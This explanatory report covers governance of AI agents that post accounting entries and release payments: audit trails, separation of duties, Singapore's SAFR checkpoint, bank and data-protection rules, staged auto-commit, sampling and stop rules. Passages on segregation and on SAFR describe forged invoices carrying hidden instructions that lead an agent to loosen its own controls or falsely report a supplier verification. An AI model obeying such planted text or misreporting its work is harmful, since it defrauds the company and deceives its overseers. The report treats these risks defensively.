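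The company first has to know that the vendor uses AI. The CAQ warns that "invisible AI" in everyday accounting systems can influence a company's financial reporting without the company knowing.

### Positions of regulators and audit firms

SEC staff had no plans in mid-2026 to write detailed rules for AI in financial reporting. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) quotes Michal Dusza, an SEC deputy chief accountant, who said in June that the technology was changing too fast for such rules. He expected the staff to issue reminders within months, probably as questions for companies to consider. One of his concerns was whether managers understand the AI in their vendors' services and what assurance the vendors give them about it.

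The PCAOB has faced criticism for moving slowly on AI. In a speech published as PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a speaker giving personal views asked whether it would lead or "continue to lag behind". In November 2025, a board member said the PCAOB had fallen behind and that audit firms needed guidance on validating models and documenting their work, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

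By May 2026, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had received dozens of letters about its priorities, and Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that AI ranked near the top. In July, the CAQ (2026) reported that the board was taking comments on its plans for new standards until August 7. Much of this debate concerns auditors' own use of AI, which CalCPA, California's accounting society, says still falls largely under existing standards. AS 2201, the board's standard for auditing internal control, dates from 2007 and contains no separate test for a company's AI.

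The main disagreement is over how well people need to understand the model. In June 2025, an SEC official called the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps a key safeguard, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). Six months later, SEC staff reminded auditors to understand and document a model's design and stressed human oversight, according to EY's *2025 AICPA & CIMA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025).

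Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance staff, prefers to test AI's results. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* describes a framework that relies on human oversight, accuracy tests, comparisons between models and monitoring for unusual results, and doesn't try to audit AI's inner workings. Corporate controllers and chief accounting officers wrote it with input from academics, so it largely reflects the views of people whose own controls are audited.

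FEI's approach is more practical, since vendors rarely let customers inspect their models, and an inspection wouldn't reveal a simple rule for choosing accounts. A company can still document the input data, the instructions, the model version and the rules that determine whether an entry posts. It could reasonably argue that these records cover the "design" it controls, and that its measured error rate covers the rest. The SEC staff haven't said whether they would agree.

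COSO calls for human involvement in proportion to the risk, which doesn't necessarily mean approving every entry. In its automatic-posting example, people handle exceptions, approve changes and check samples.

KPMG advises any company that finds a problem with its AI's design or output to ask whether the problem is also a control deficiency. The team that missed an accrual in COSO's example might therefore have had to assess its earlier controls as well as add alerts.

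### The record of one unreviewed posting

When nobody reviews an entry before it posts, the company needs a record that lets someone reconstruct the decision later. COSO recommends full audit trails for unattended postings. For areas of significant impact, it mentions logs of prompts, outputs, model versions and settings. The table shows what the record could look like for a card purchase of packing tape.

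| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Bank line 48213 and the receipt, saved as the software received it |
| Model and configuration | Vendor's model version 5.2, company prompt version 14, account list of October 1 |
| Output | $312.40 to packaging expense |
| Confidence score | 0.974 |
| Threshold at the time | 0.950, with a link to the approval of that threshold |
| Rule checks | Month open: passed. Below $5,000: passed. Known supplier: passed. Duplicate search: passed |
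| Time and identity | October 7, 2026, 14:32:08, posted by the agent's own user account |
| Reversal | None, or the date, person, reason and correcting entry |

The record should contain the threshold that applied at the time, not just a link to the current setting. If the company later raises the threshold to 0.98, an auditor who looked only at the current setting would think the software had violated it. An entry such as "all checks passed" is too vague, because it doesn't show whether the duplicate search ran or the software skipped it after a connection failed.

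The agent needs its own user account. If it logs in as a clerk, its entries will look like the clerk's work, and nobody will be able to count or sample the unreviewed ones separately.

A program outside the agent's control should write the record, and neither the agent nor its users should be able to edit it. When someone reverses an entry, the system should add the reversal and keep the original. Otherwise, a corrected mistake could disappear from the error rate.

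The saved output is more useful than being able to rerun the model, because a year later the vendor may have retired that version, or the same model may give a different answer. An AI-written explanation can't replace the saved output either, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The record can show what the software received and which conditions it met, but an accountant still has to check the receipt to decide whether the answer was right.

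Good records also make a repeated mistake easier to fix. If an accountant finds a software subscription recorded in the wrong account, the company can search for every entry with the same prompt version and account. If 400 of 10,000 transactions had this error, the company could find them all without reading every transaction.

Storage costs are small. At two kilobytes each, 10,000 records a month need about 20 megabytes, plus the receipts, which the company keeps anyway. COSO says the purpose of documentation is traceability, not paperwork, and that companies should document more where the risk is greater. A company could keep less detail for drafts that never post.

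A log of completed postings won't show an entry that the software failed to make. To find missing entries, the company also needs to record the items the software sent to people and compare the number of items received with the number posted, discarded or still waiting. This comparison won't catch a missing accrual, which has no incoming document, so the company also needs a list of the accruals it expects.

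### Who can configure the agent

An AI agent adds another role to the usual segregation of duties, because whoever configures the agent can influence every decision it makes. COSO recommends separating the power to change AI settings from the authority to approve or review the results, and lists malicious configuration changes as a fraud risk.

Suppose an accounts payable manager secretly owns a consulting company. The manager adds it to the list of suppliers whose invoices post without review, then submits a $4,900 invoice each month. The invoices stay below the wholesaler's $5,000 item limit and its $25,000 quarterly limit per supplier, but they cost the wholesaler $58,800 a year. The person who releases payments sees an ordinary posted invoice each time.

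At the wholesaler, the duties could work as follows:

- The accounts payable manager can request a change but can't make it.
- An accountant outside the payables team tests the change on past transactions.
- The controller and one other manager approve it.
- A system administrator installs the approved version and can't post entries or release payments.
- Someone who took no part in the change checks a sample of the entries that follow.

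The agent shouldn't be able to change its threshold, its instructions or the list of suppliers whose invoices it can process. If it could, a forged invoice with hidden instructions might cause it to loosen its own controls.

These restrictions have to cover prompts and reference documents as well as the settings screen. Adding "treat invoices from this supplier as approved" to a prompt can have the same effect as changing the program. COSO therefore recommends giving prompts a version history, an approval process and a way to return to the previous version. Documents the model consults need similar protection, because an employee could change the agent's answers by replacing the company's expense policy.

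Software that learns from corrections makes separation of duties harder. If a clerk repeatedly recodes personal purchases as office supplies, the model may start doing the same without anyone changing its settings. The company could require a second person to approve corrections before the model learns from them, or turn learning off and update the model on a schedule.

A small company may not have six people for these roles. AS 2201 recognizes that smaller companies have fewer opportunities to divide duties and directs auditors to consider whether the companies' alternative controls work. For example, a company with two staff accountants could have the system email its owner and its outside accountant whenever a setting changes. Neither staff accountant should be able to turn those emails off, and the outside accountant could then test a few entries posted under the new setting.

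## Where financial regulators and public bodies have drawn the line

Financial regulators mostly supervise banks, brokers and insurers, so few of their AI rules apply directly to a wholesaler that uses software to pay its own bills. Data protection law applies more widely because it covers any business that makes certain decisions about people. The rules for banks can still help the wholesaler design its own controls, and its bank may have to follow them.

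None of the documents in the table gives an error rate or confidence score at which a company can drop human review. The closest thing to a numerical threshold is a US law, much older than today's AI, that lets federal agencies pay small bills without examining each one.

| Document | Legal force | Who it covers | When a person gets involved | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore white paper on AI agents | None; an industry proposal | Financial institutions that choose to use it | When the institution's own rules send an action to a person | Each institution sets its own |
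| Singapore guidelines on AI risk | Supervisory expectations | All financial institutions in Singapore | In proportion to the risk | None reported |
| Singapore framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Any organization | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | None |
| US guidance on model risk | Not enforceable | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Not addressed for generative or agentic AI, which it excludes | None for AI agents |
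| FINRA report on brokerage firms | Creates no new duties | US brokerage firms | Where each firm decides it is needed | None |
| EU and UK data protection law | Binding | Organizations that handle personal data | When someone challenges a significant automated decision about them | None |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with credit-scoring duties from December 2027 | Providers and users of listed high-risk systems | Through continuing oversight by trained people | None for credit scoring |
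| US law on voucher sampling | Binding | Federal agencies | When a voucher is in the sample or above the limit | A maximum amount per voucher |

### Singapore's checkpoint for AI agents

Singapore has the most detailed proposal for deciding when an AI agent needs a person's approval. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper it wrote with banks and financial technology companies.

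SAFR is an industry proposal, not supervisory guidance. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR also doesn't anticipate what future guidance will require. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS's chairman made no commitment and gave no timeline in response to a question about making SAFR mandatory.

The proposal addresses a gap in existing controls. Banks test a model before they release it and audit the results afterwards, but often nothing checks an action just before it happens. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the parts of the checkpoint that SAFR would add, which work together roughly as follows:

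1. The agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
2. The system checks the agent's identity against a register before it evaluates anything else.
3. It compares the action with the institution's rulebook. The rules can come from law, company policy or a mandate, meaning the authority a user has given the agent.
4. A "disposition engine" chooses one of four outcomes: execute the action automatically, allow it but flag it for monitoring, send it to a person, or deny it.
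5. An audit log records the decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

#### A payment under SAFR

In SAFR's payments and treasury case, agents carry out routine transactions within mandates that someone has defined in advance. The person makes the decision when setting the mandate, so the agent doesn't need approval for each payment within it.

Suppose the wholesaler's bank offers a payment agent. The wholesaler authorizes it to pay matched invoices of up to $5,000 each and to move cash between the wholesaler's own two accounts. The bank could set its rules to produce these outcomes:

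| Proposed action | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $4,800 to the carton supplier's long-used account | Execute | Routine and within the mandate |
| Move $40,000 between the wholesaler's own accounts, four times the usual amount | Execute and flag | Unusual but easy to undo |
| Pay $4,800 to a supplier whose account number changed two days ago | Send to a person | Unusual and hard to undo |
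| Pay a $7,500 invoice | Deny | Above the mandate |

SAFR leaves the rules to each institution, so a different bank might send the $7,500 invoice to a person instead of denying it. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors from the white paper for setting these rules: reversibility, the amount of money, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how new or unusual the action is.

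The model's confidence isn't one of the five, although other controls can test the quality of its evidence. Leaving confidence out makes sense for payments, since a model can copy a fraudster's account number with high confidence.

The option to execute and flag suits the transfer between the wholesaler's own accounts, because an employee who sees the flag an hour later can move the money back. It would offer little protection for an instant payment to a stranger, so an institution should use it only when it can still undo the action after someone reviews it.

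When the system asks a person to approve an action, that person needs enough information and time to decide. Boksic reports that the white paper criticizes current practice, in which the request may be just an email alert or a dashboard flag, with no deadline or record for auditors. If the bank adds a deadline, an unanswered payment request should expire.

#### What the audit log records

For each decision, the log contains the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the outcome, the rules applied, the basis for the outcome, and how long each stage took. Much of this resembles the record a company needs for an entry that posts without review. The main addition is the mandate, which shows who gave the agent authority to move the money and how far that authority went.

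The log covers every decision, including refused payments, which can reveal an attack. For example, an agent might try to pay the same new account $4,900, $4,700 and $4,500 in one afternoon. If the system stops each attempt, a log of only completed payments would not include any of them.

#### Limits of the agent's own account

The agent supplies much of the information in the envelope. Boksic notes that, according to the white paper itself, a sophisticated attack could make an agent submit a false but internally consistent account of its work. For example, hidden text in a forged invoice might lead the agent to falsely report that someone had phoned the supplier to confirm its bank details.

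The checkpoint can catch this only if it uses a record the agent didn't write, such as a separate system where an employee would have entered the call. Boksic works for Treblle, which sells software that records such evidence, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem. But an attacker who controls the agent's report can defeat any check that relies on the report alone.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. An institution can build the agent to produce an envelope before each action, or put a gateway in front of an existing agent to intercept its requests to other programs. The gateway may be quicker to add, but it covers only the requests that pass through it. An agent that uses accounting software through its ordinary screens, as Microsoft's Payables Agent does, might need another control where the software releases a payment.

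Companies including Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and the bank OCBC contributed examples to SAFR. Their participation suggests the design is practical enough for large payment companies to try, but it doesn't show how many wrong payments the checkpoint stops or how many correct ones it delays.

### What Singapore expects of financial institutions

MAS set out its own expectations in its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, issued on October 7, 2026. The guidelines cover all financial institutions in Singapore and all forms of AI. Under MAS's general policy, failing to follow guidelines isn't an offense in itself, but it can affect how MAS rates an institution's risk.

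The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects financial institutions to have controls including human oversight, testing, data governance, cybersecurity, monitoring and change management. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* explains that an institution should apply these controls in proportion to its risk. Software could therefore act without a person approving each item, provided the institution can justify allowing it.

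The risk assessment has to consider how much autonomy the AI has and what could happen if it performs badly. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic policies are enough when AI drafts emails or summarizes internal meetings, because poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls because they can greatly affect customers.

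A bank's own invoice processing falls between these examples. If AI suggests an account for a $300 stationery bill and a clerk makes the entry, basic policies may be enough. If an agent can also create suppliers and release payments, it has more autonomy and a mistake can cost much more. The bank should assess each of these actions separately, even if one vendor sells them as a single product.

The institution must also keep an inventory of its AI systems that lists each system's approved uses and who is accountable for it. It remains responsible for AI supplied by a vendor. If it can't reduce a vendor's risk to an acceptable level, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. A bank would struggle to meet these expectations if it let an accounting vendor switch on automatic posting without telling anyone.

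The guidelines take effect in two stages. Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, apply from October 7, 2027. Sections 5 and 6, on controls over the AI's life cycle and the staff and technology to support them, apply from October 7, 2028, according to The Business Times and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The Straits Times gives the second date as October 8, 2028.

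An institution that wants a full quarter of test results and a second quarter to confirm its threshold has to start collecting evidence by April 2028 to finish in time for the second stage. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance, so the expectations for agents could become more specific before then.

#### Approval before irreversible actions

Another Singapore document is more relevant to the wholesaler because it covers organizations in any industry. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that promotes and regulates digital technology, published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organizations define checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's action, especially if the action is high-stakes or irreversible, and gives payments as an example of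 the irreversible kind.

Read strictly, that advice would require approval for every payment, including those SAFR would let an agent make within a mandate. The disagreement is partly about what counts as irreversible. A payment to a regular supplier may be final under the bank's rules, but the supplier will usually refund a duplicate. SAFR can account for this because it treats reversibility as one factor among several.

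The wholesaler could follow the spirit of both documents by requiring approval for payments to new or recently changed accounts and for any payment above $5,000. It could let software pay smaller invoices from established suppliers, up to a daily limit. Those payments wouldn't be fully reversible, but the company would know the most it could lose before someone noticed a problem.

Under the framework, users should also know what actions an agent can take, what data it can access, and whom to contact about a problem, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's summary. At the wholesaler, a payables clerk should know whether the agent only prepares payments or can also release them. A clerk who believes a manager will check everything later may let a doubtful invoice through.

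### US banks and brokers

US bank regulators have issued less guidance on AI agents than Singapore has. On April 17, 2026, the three main federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. They explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new and fast-changing to cover. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as *Model Risk Management* (2026).

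The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies won't criticize a bank for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or have activities outside traditional community banking.

The way the agencies define a model has odd consequences for invoice processing. They include complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude software that simply follows fixed rules. Suppose a large bank has three ways to code its supplier invoices:

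- A rule that sends every telephone bill to telephone expense is outside the guidance because it makes no statistical estimate.
- A traditional machine-learning model that estimates the probability of each account is probably inside it.
- A language-model agent that reads the invoice and chooses an account is outside it because the agencies exclude such systems.

The bank could therefore move the same task outside the guidance by replacing the second system with the third, even if the third made more mistakes. A cautious bank would keep the old standard for both. The guidance covers testing, validation, continuing monitoring and vendor products, and a bank is free to apply those practices to an agent.

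The exclusion also leaves a bank's other duties in place. Federal safety-and-soundness standards call for internal controls suited to a bank's size and the risk of its activities. If an agent paid $5 million in forged invoices, the bank couldn't excuse weak payment controls by pointing out that the model guidance didn't cover agents.

In April, the agencies said they would soon ask for public comments on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. A request for information doesn't create new duties, so a bank shouldn't wait for it before deciding who can approve an agent's payments.

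#### Brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, addresses AI agents more directly. In its *2026 FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA lists agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk. It also warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user intended, and that a decision involving many steps may be hard to trace afterwards.

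FINRA suggests that firms consider where to keep a person involved, how to track what AI agents do, and how to restrict their access and actions. It doesn't list which decisions need human approval. FINRA's report creates no new legal requirements, but its existing rules on supervision still apply when a firm uses AI.

A brokerage firm could reasonably treat payments out of customer accounts differently from its office supply invoices, because a mistake with a customer's money can break rules that protect customers as well as cost the firm money. The wholesaler has no customer accounts, so FINRA's most useful advice for it is to limit what an agent can access. For example, an agent that codes card purchases doesn't need permission to send money.

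### Decisions about people in the EU and UK

Unlike bank regulators, European law focuses on whether an automated decision has a serious effect on a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

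Article 22 allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by other legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organization relies on the contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. This review can come after the decision, so Article 22 doesn't always require someone to approve it first.

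#### Why coding an invoice is usually outside the rule

When AI software records a freelance designer's $600 invoice as a marketing expense, the GDPR still governs how the wholesaler stores and uses the designer's name and bank details on the invoice. But the choice of account doesn't change what the designer receives or is allowed to do, and the designer would probably never know if the software chose the wrong one.

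The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may apply, however, when software refuses a customer credit, such as when a florist who trades under her own name asks for 30 days to pay for packaging. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Whether a refusal is significant enough for the rules to apply depends on its effect. Losing the only supplier willing to offer credit could put the florist out of business, but having to pay $50 immediately probably wouldn't.

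If the customer is a limited company, Article 22 normally doesn't apply because the GDPR protects people, not companies. But the wholesaler may check the personal credit history of the company's owner, or ask the owner to guarantee the debt. The decision could then affect the owner personally, so Article 22 may apply even though the customer is a company.

A business can't avoid the rule just by splitting the scoring and the final decision between two companies. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender or other business draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to deal with the person.

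A similar problem can arise inside one finance department. Suppose software credits the florist's payment to another customer and, 30 days later, a second program blocks her account for non-payment. Matching the payment was routine bookkeeping, but it led to a decision that may significantly affect her. The wholesaler could keep matching payments automatically but have a person check the evidence before cutting off a sole trader's credit.

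Employee expenses need similar care. Coding a hotel bill as travel has little effect on the employee, but automatically rejecting a $3,000 claim and deducting the money from their salary might have a significant effect.

#### When human involvement counts

European data protection authorities have long held that a human reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the result, so a decision may still fall under the rule even if a person clicks "approve" on every refusal. An employee who receives only a score and can't see why the software refused the florist would have trouble meeting that standard.

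In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect on February 5, 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Organizations now have more freedom to make significant decisions this way, though stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

An organization that automates such a decision must tell people about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The UK change makes it easier for the wholesaler to automate a credit refusal, but someone must still be able to reconsider it. If 2% of 1,000 sole traders challenge a refusal each year and each review takes an hour, the wholesaler needs about 20 hours of staff time. Reviewing all 1,000 in advance would take 1,000 hours, but it might keep some customers who would otherwise leave without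 complaining.

#### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or give them credit scores, but not those that detect financial fraud. Choosing a ledger account isn't on the high-risk list. However, a model that codes invoices could come under the high-risk rules if it were also used to score a sole trader for credit.

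A business that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to understand the system's limits, recognize their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. The Act doesn't require them to approve every credit decision. It requires two people to confirm certain matches by remote biometric identification systems, but sets no number of reviewers for credit decisions.

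These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has moved the date for this group of systems to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a lender can't wait until then to offer people a human review.

Consumer lenders have an earlier deadline of November 20, 2026, when the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive starts to apply. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for an explanation and have a person review the decision. The directive doesn't cover the wholesaler's credit to business customers, but it may cover a furniture shop that offers loans to households.

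### US federal payments checked by sample

Since 1964, US law has let federal agencies examine a random sample of small vouchers and pay the rest without examining them. A voucher is the document that supports a government payment, such as a supplier's invoice with the agency's authorization.

The current provision, section 3521 of Title 31 of the US Code, includes several conditions:

- The head of the agency must decide that sampling will save money.
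- The Comptroller General, who runs the Government Accountability Office (GAO), can set the largest voucher that an agency may include.
- When GAO reviews the agency's accounting system, it must evaluate whether the sampling procedure is adequate and effective.
- An official who approves an unexamined voucher in good faith isn't liable for a mistake, provided the official and the agency diligently try to recover the money.

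Without the protection from liability, federal officials who certify payments can have to repay improper ones themselves. They would then have good reason to review every $40 invoice, even if each review cost the government more than it saved.

GAO's limit was $2,500 per voucher for many years, and an agency would need to confirm the current figure before setting up a procedure. For a private company, the amount is less useful than the law's conditions, which combine a cap on each loss with a random sample and a duty to pursue mistaken payments.

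The requirement to save money works much like the break-even formula. Suppose an agency pays 10,000 small vouchers a month, averaging $400 each. Examining a voucher costs $5, and examination catches 60% of the money that would otherwise be paid by mistake. Examining every voucher saves money only if more than about 2.1% of the total would be paid by mistake ($5 / (0.6 × $400)). At an error rate of 0.5%, the agency would spend $50,000 a month to prevent $12,000 of mistaken payments.

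Examining 600 random vouchers instead would cost $3,000 and show whether the error rate had risen enough to justify examining them all.

This law is a precedent for paying bills without a person examining each one, but it doesn't show that AI is reliable enough to prepare the vouchers. Congress passed it for vouchers that people prepared, and an agency still needs other controls over who can place an order and confirm a delivery. The government can also often deduct an overpayment from its next payment to the same supplier.

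The precedent therefore fits small payments to established suppliers best, and it offers little support for letting software change bank details without review.

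## Extending, monitoring and withdrawing permission to commit

A federal agency that pays small vouchers without examining each one still has to examine a random sample. A company that lets AI post entries without review needs similar checks, because it based that permission on tests of past transactions, and suppliers, models and accounting policies change.

### Four stages for one category

The wholesaler could start with card purchases that have a high confidence score and come from suppliers already on file. Assume there are 8,000 a month and that about 1% are wrong. The limits and periods in the table are illustrative.

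| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run, one quarter | At most six errors in 300 items that played no part in choosing the threshold | Controller |
| Approval of every item, one month including the close | Entries post once and in the right month; staff can find and reverse a test batch; fewer than six errors in a fresh sample of 200 | Controller and a second manager |
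| Auto-commit up to $500, three months | Fewer than six errors in each monthly sample of 200; at most six errors in 300 items between $500 and $5,000 | Controller and a second manager |
| Auto-commit up to $5,000 | Monthly samples continue for as long as the permission does | Controller and a second manager, every year |

Software with a true error rate of 1% has about a 97% chance of passing the 300-item test, while software with a rate of 5% has less than a 1% chance. Under a stricter limit of three errors, the software with the 1% rate would fail about a third of the time.

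A successful demonstration can't replace these tests. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested 72 combinations of model, set-up and document task. In 57, the software got at least one case entirely right, but only 32 met a standard for regular use, which included 99% accuracy across every case and repeat. One model scored 93% overall but 32% on reconciliation, so good results in one category don't justify permission in another.

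Ahuja also used half the cases to set review thresholds, then applied them to the other half. Among tools that gave sources and confidence levels, the remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 combinations. In the other three, errors were within that limit on the first half but exceeded it on the second. The study is small, and most of its documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a finance department may see more failures.

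Approving all 8,000 items costs the wholesaler $12,000 a month, so that stage should be short. It tests things a shadow run can't, such as whether the software posts an entry twice after a lost connection. Kenneth Paqvalén told CFO Upside that any process that can produce an entry should also have a way to reverse a mistake. This stage is a good time to try the reversal.

The $500 limit caps the loss on each item, but success below it is weak evidence that the software will handle larger purchases correctly. A $3,000 purchase is more likely to be equipment that should be recorded as an asset. People still approve larger purchases during the third stage, so the company can measure the software's accuracy on them before raising the limit.

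Any one of the people involved should be able to return the category to human approval, but restoring auto-commit should require both signatures. The category should also return to human approval if nobody completes the monthly sample.

### Monitoring committed entries

The company finds an error in an unreviewed entry only if someone looks at it. Suppose 80 of the wholesaler's 8,000 entries are wrong and employees notice a quarter of them. They make 20 corrections, which suggests an accuracy of 99.75%. If the error rate then rises to 5%, 400 entries are wrong. If busy employees notice only one in 20 of these, they would again make 20 corrections, and the company would see no change.

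Some errors also benefit the only people likely to notice them, such as customers who are refunded twice, so those people have little reason to report them. Pingoru's *Worldline incident* (2026), a copy of the payment company's status page, includes a February report that Worldline's systems were issuing duplicate refunds and had probably been doing so since before the end of November.

Random samples avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone complaining. They also catch errors that automated warnings can't. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* points out that even if AI caught every error it can recognize, it would miss other types, which ordinary review of unflagged cases can find.

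The checking standard has to stay the same from month to month. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI software that writes medical notes, found that the share of notes with flagged problems went from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. If a new accountant checks the wholesaler's sample more strictly, the error rate may seem to jump. Both accountants can check the same month's sample to see how much of the difference comes from their standards.

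Other measures cost less and can give earlier warning:

| Measure | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entries reversed | The software is making more mistakes, or staff are looking harder | Errors nobody notices |
| Number of exceptions | A supplier changed its invoices, or a connection failed | Wrong entries with high scores |
| Distribution of confidence scores | New kinds of transactions, or a changed model | A model that is wrong as confidently as before |
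| Differences from bank and supplier statements | Duplicate, missing or misdirected payments | Correct amounts in the wrong account |

For example, 80% of the wholesaler's transactions normally score above the threshold. Chance alone would rarely move that share by more than a percentage point in a month of 10,000 transactions. If it jumps to 88%, the software may have become more accurate, or it may only be assigning higher scores. The company should check the newly admitted entries before treating the smaller queue as an improvement.

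*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust the threshold automatically using spot checks. An expert checks every item below the threshold and a random share of those above it, say 2%. At 2%, each error found above the threshold probably means that about 49 others were missed, so it raises the threshold sharply. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the company is willing to let 20% of errors go uncaught, one error found by a spot check raises the threshold as much as 195 errors found below it would lower it.

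Over time, the share of errors that escape settles close to the target, even if the transactions change. But Gibbs and colleagues assume that the expert finds every error in a checked item, and their basic guarantee is weak when errors are rare. Because the target is a share of all errors, it also doesn't cap the number that escape. If the wholesaler's errors rose from 300 a month to 1,500, a 20% target would let through 300 instead of 60, so the wholesaler would still need a limit on the error rate among committed entries. It could let the method raise the threshold automatically but require the usual signatures to lower it.

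### A stop rule

Suppose the wholesaler accepts an error rate of 1% and checks 200 random committed entries a month. At that rate it expects two errors, but by chance it will sometimes find four or five. It therefore needs to decide in advance how many errors will make it stop auto-commit.

If a share p of entries is wrong, the chance of finding six or more errors in 200 is

1 − Σ C(200, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to 5

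where C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i entries from 200. At p = 1% the result is 1.6%, so a rule that stops at six errors gives a false alarm about once every five years. At p = 5% it is 93.8%. The table compares this rule with smaller samples, each with a stopping point that keeps false alarms below 2%.

| Monthly sample | Stop at | False alarm at 1% | Catches 2% | Catches 3% | Catches 5% |
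|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 errors | 1.4% | 8% | 19% | 46% |
| 100 | 4 errors | 1.8% | 14% | 35% | 74% |
| 200 | 6 errors | 1.6% | 21% | 56% | 94% |

If the wholesaler checked only 50 entries a month, it would miss a rise in the error rate to 5% in more than half of the months, and each missed month would add 320 wrong entries. Checking 200 entries at five minutes each costs $750 a month, and checking only 50 would save about $560 of that.

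Even with the larger sample, a small rise in the error rate takes a long time to detect. If the rate doubles to 2%, the rule takes nearly five months on average to stop the software. These figures also depend on the accountant finding every error in the sample. An accountant who finds only 60% of them would measure a true error rate of 5% as 3%, and the chance of stopping the software that month would fall from 94% to 56%.

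The wholesaler can count errors daily instead of waiting until month-end. If it checks ten entries each working day and stops the software at the sixth error, the monthly false-alarm rate stays the same. If the error rate rises to 5%, it will stop the software after about 12 working days on average.

An error rate of 5% is still below the wholesaler's break-even rate of 6.25%, so reviewing every entry may cost more than it saves. The wholesaler should still let the rule stop the software, because a jump from 1% to 5% probably means something has changed. The wholesaler no longer knows whether the errors share a cause, how much they cost or whether the rate is still rising.

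An error count also treats all errors alike. One entry that got past a fixed block, such as a posting to a closed month, is enough reason to stop the AI from committing entries without approval. Two errors caused by one supplier's new invoice format are enough to require approval for that supplier's invoices again, even if the rest of the sample has no errors.

After a stop, someone should recheck the supposed errors, since the accountant may be wrong. Ahuja found a mistake in one answer key that had marked two models wrong for correct answers. A third model had looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. The software should stay off during this check. Managers also shouldn't just draw another sample, because with a true error rate of 3%, it has a 44% chance of passing even if nobody has fixed anything.

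### Changes that require a retest

A stop rule finds a problem after the software has posted wrong entries. Retesting after a known change can find it beforehand.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to retest | What needs approval meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Scores above the threshold become less reliable | The saved test items, then a sample of new entries | The whole category |
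| Prompt change | A fix for one supplier alters the coding of others | The saved test items | The whole category |
| New supplier template | The software misreads a date, discount or total | The supplier's next few invoices | That supplier |
| New accounting policy | The software keeps following the old policy | The saved items, after accountants recode them | The accounts the policy affects |

A few invoices are often enough to test software on a new template, because if it misreads a field on one, it will probably misread it on the next. A policy change needs more care because it can make the answers in the test set wrong. If the wholesaler starts recording laptops above $1,000 as assets but forgets to update those answers, software that still records them as expenses will be marked correct.

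Changes that seem cosmetic can also alter amounts. In January 2026, the payment company Nuvei changed how its monthly statements displayed certain card fees. According to Nuvei's *January End of Month Fees Billing Issue Summary and FAQ* (2026), the update added an incorrect fixed fee to several categories, and Nuvei overbilled its customers.

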